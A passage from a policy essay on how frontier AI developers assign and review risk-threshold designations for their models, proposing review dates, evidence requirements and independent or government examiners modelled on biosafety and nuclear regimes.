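*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Both happen before the model goes on sale, so neither requires OpenAI to revisit its designation afterwards. A review date would require this. Six months after applying the label, the developer would have to confirm it, withdraw it, or renew it and explain what it had done in the meantime to find out whether the model has the capability. Anthropic could do this in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months.

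A renewal date by itself accomplishes little, because a company can renew a label by writing a paragraph expressing regret. Trade law avoids this by requiring a country to look for the missing evidence, and Japan lost a case because it had not done so. The equivalent for AI would be a review of what the company tested, with any renewal that lacks new evidence counted as a failure.

A review may also come too late to matter for the model it covers. By the time a trial of Opus 4's generation was published, newer models had replaced it, and few people would care about a verdict on a retired product. It makes more sense to review whether models with similar scores on the same tests help novices in a laboratory. That question stays relevant because the same doubt applies to every later model that inherits the label. A single well-run study could then settle the label for many models.

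Biologists have long had a rule of this sort. The US government's laboratory safety manual requires scientists to handle a microbe closely related to one from the highest containment level at that level too, until they have enough data to confirm or change its placement. AI companies borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from this system, but their rules for uncertain cases give much less detail on how to confirm or change a placement.

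### Confirmation by outsiders

All of these remedies rely on a developer to report its own doubts truthfully, and outsiders have few ways to check. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors in their frameworks. They also found that discretionary phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept a commitment. OpenAI's November post uses similar wording: the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is separate from the body selling the model, but both are part of the same organization.

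Outside testers already take part. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusion: "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate Anthropic's AI research. This is a good way to state confidence because it makes clear what METR believes, how strongly, and which of the threshold's two conditions the belief concerns. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, so the test was conservative for this purpose. But Mowshowitz thought METR had been able to run too few tests to have much more than anecdotes.

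Two proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more access to AI companies. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (GovAI, September), Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors working inside a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems more deeply and flexibly than visitors can. This would have helped with Anthropic's research threshold, where much of the evidence is internal and redacted. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside the companies and have federal agencies and national laboratories set a common scale of hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards. It takes the categories used for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens as its model.

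A common national scale would end the confusion between one company's High and another's CB-1, and government examiners would have no product to protect. But it wouldn't remove the middle zone. An examiner looking at a 2.53-fold uplift measured in a few dozen volunteers would be as unable to settle the question as Anthropic was, so the scale would need a precautionary designation as well as a confirmed one. Government scales can even make inflation worse if officials, fearing blame, put every doubtful model in the higher category and leave it there.

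Examiners would be most useful where tests are cheap and results are hard to fake. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network gave independent support to OpenAI's claim about Astra within about three months, which no outside body has done for any biological designation. In biology, money and time are bigger obstacles than access. A trial with enough novices to detect a small gain would be expensive, and by the formula above, it is worth at most the price of the safeguards to any one developer. It is worth much more to everyone together, since the answer would apply to every company's models and to those that people can download freely, so governments, or the companies jointly, are natural funders. The Frontier Model Forum has already shared the cost of one study on novices, and a larger one could be designed from the start to settle whether the labels that developers have kept in place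 since 2025 are warranted.
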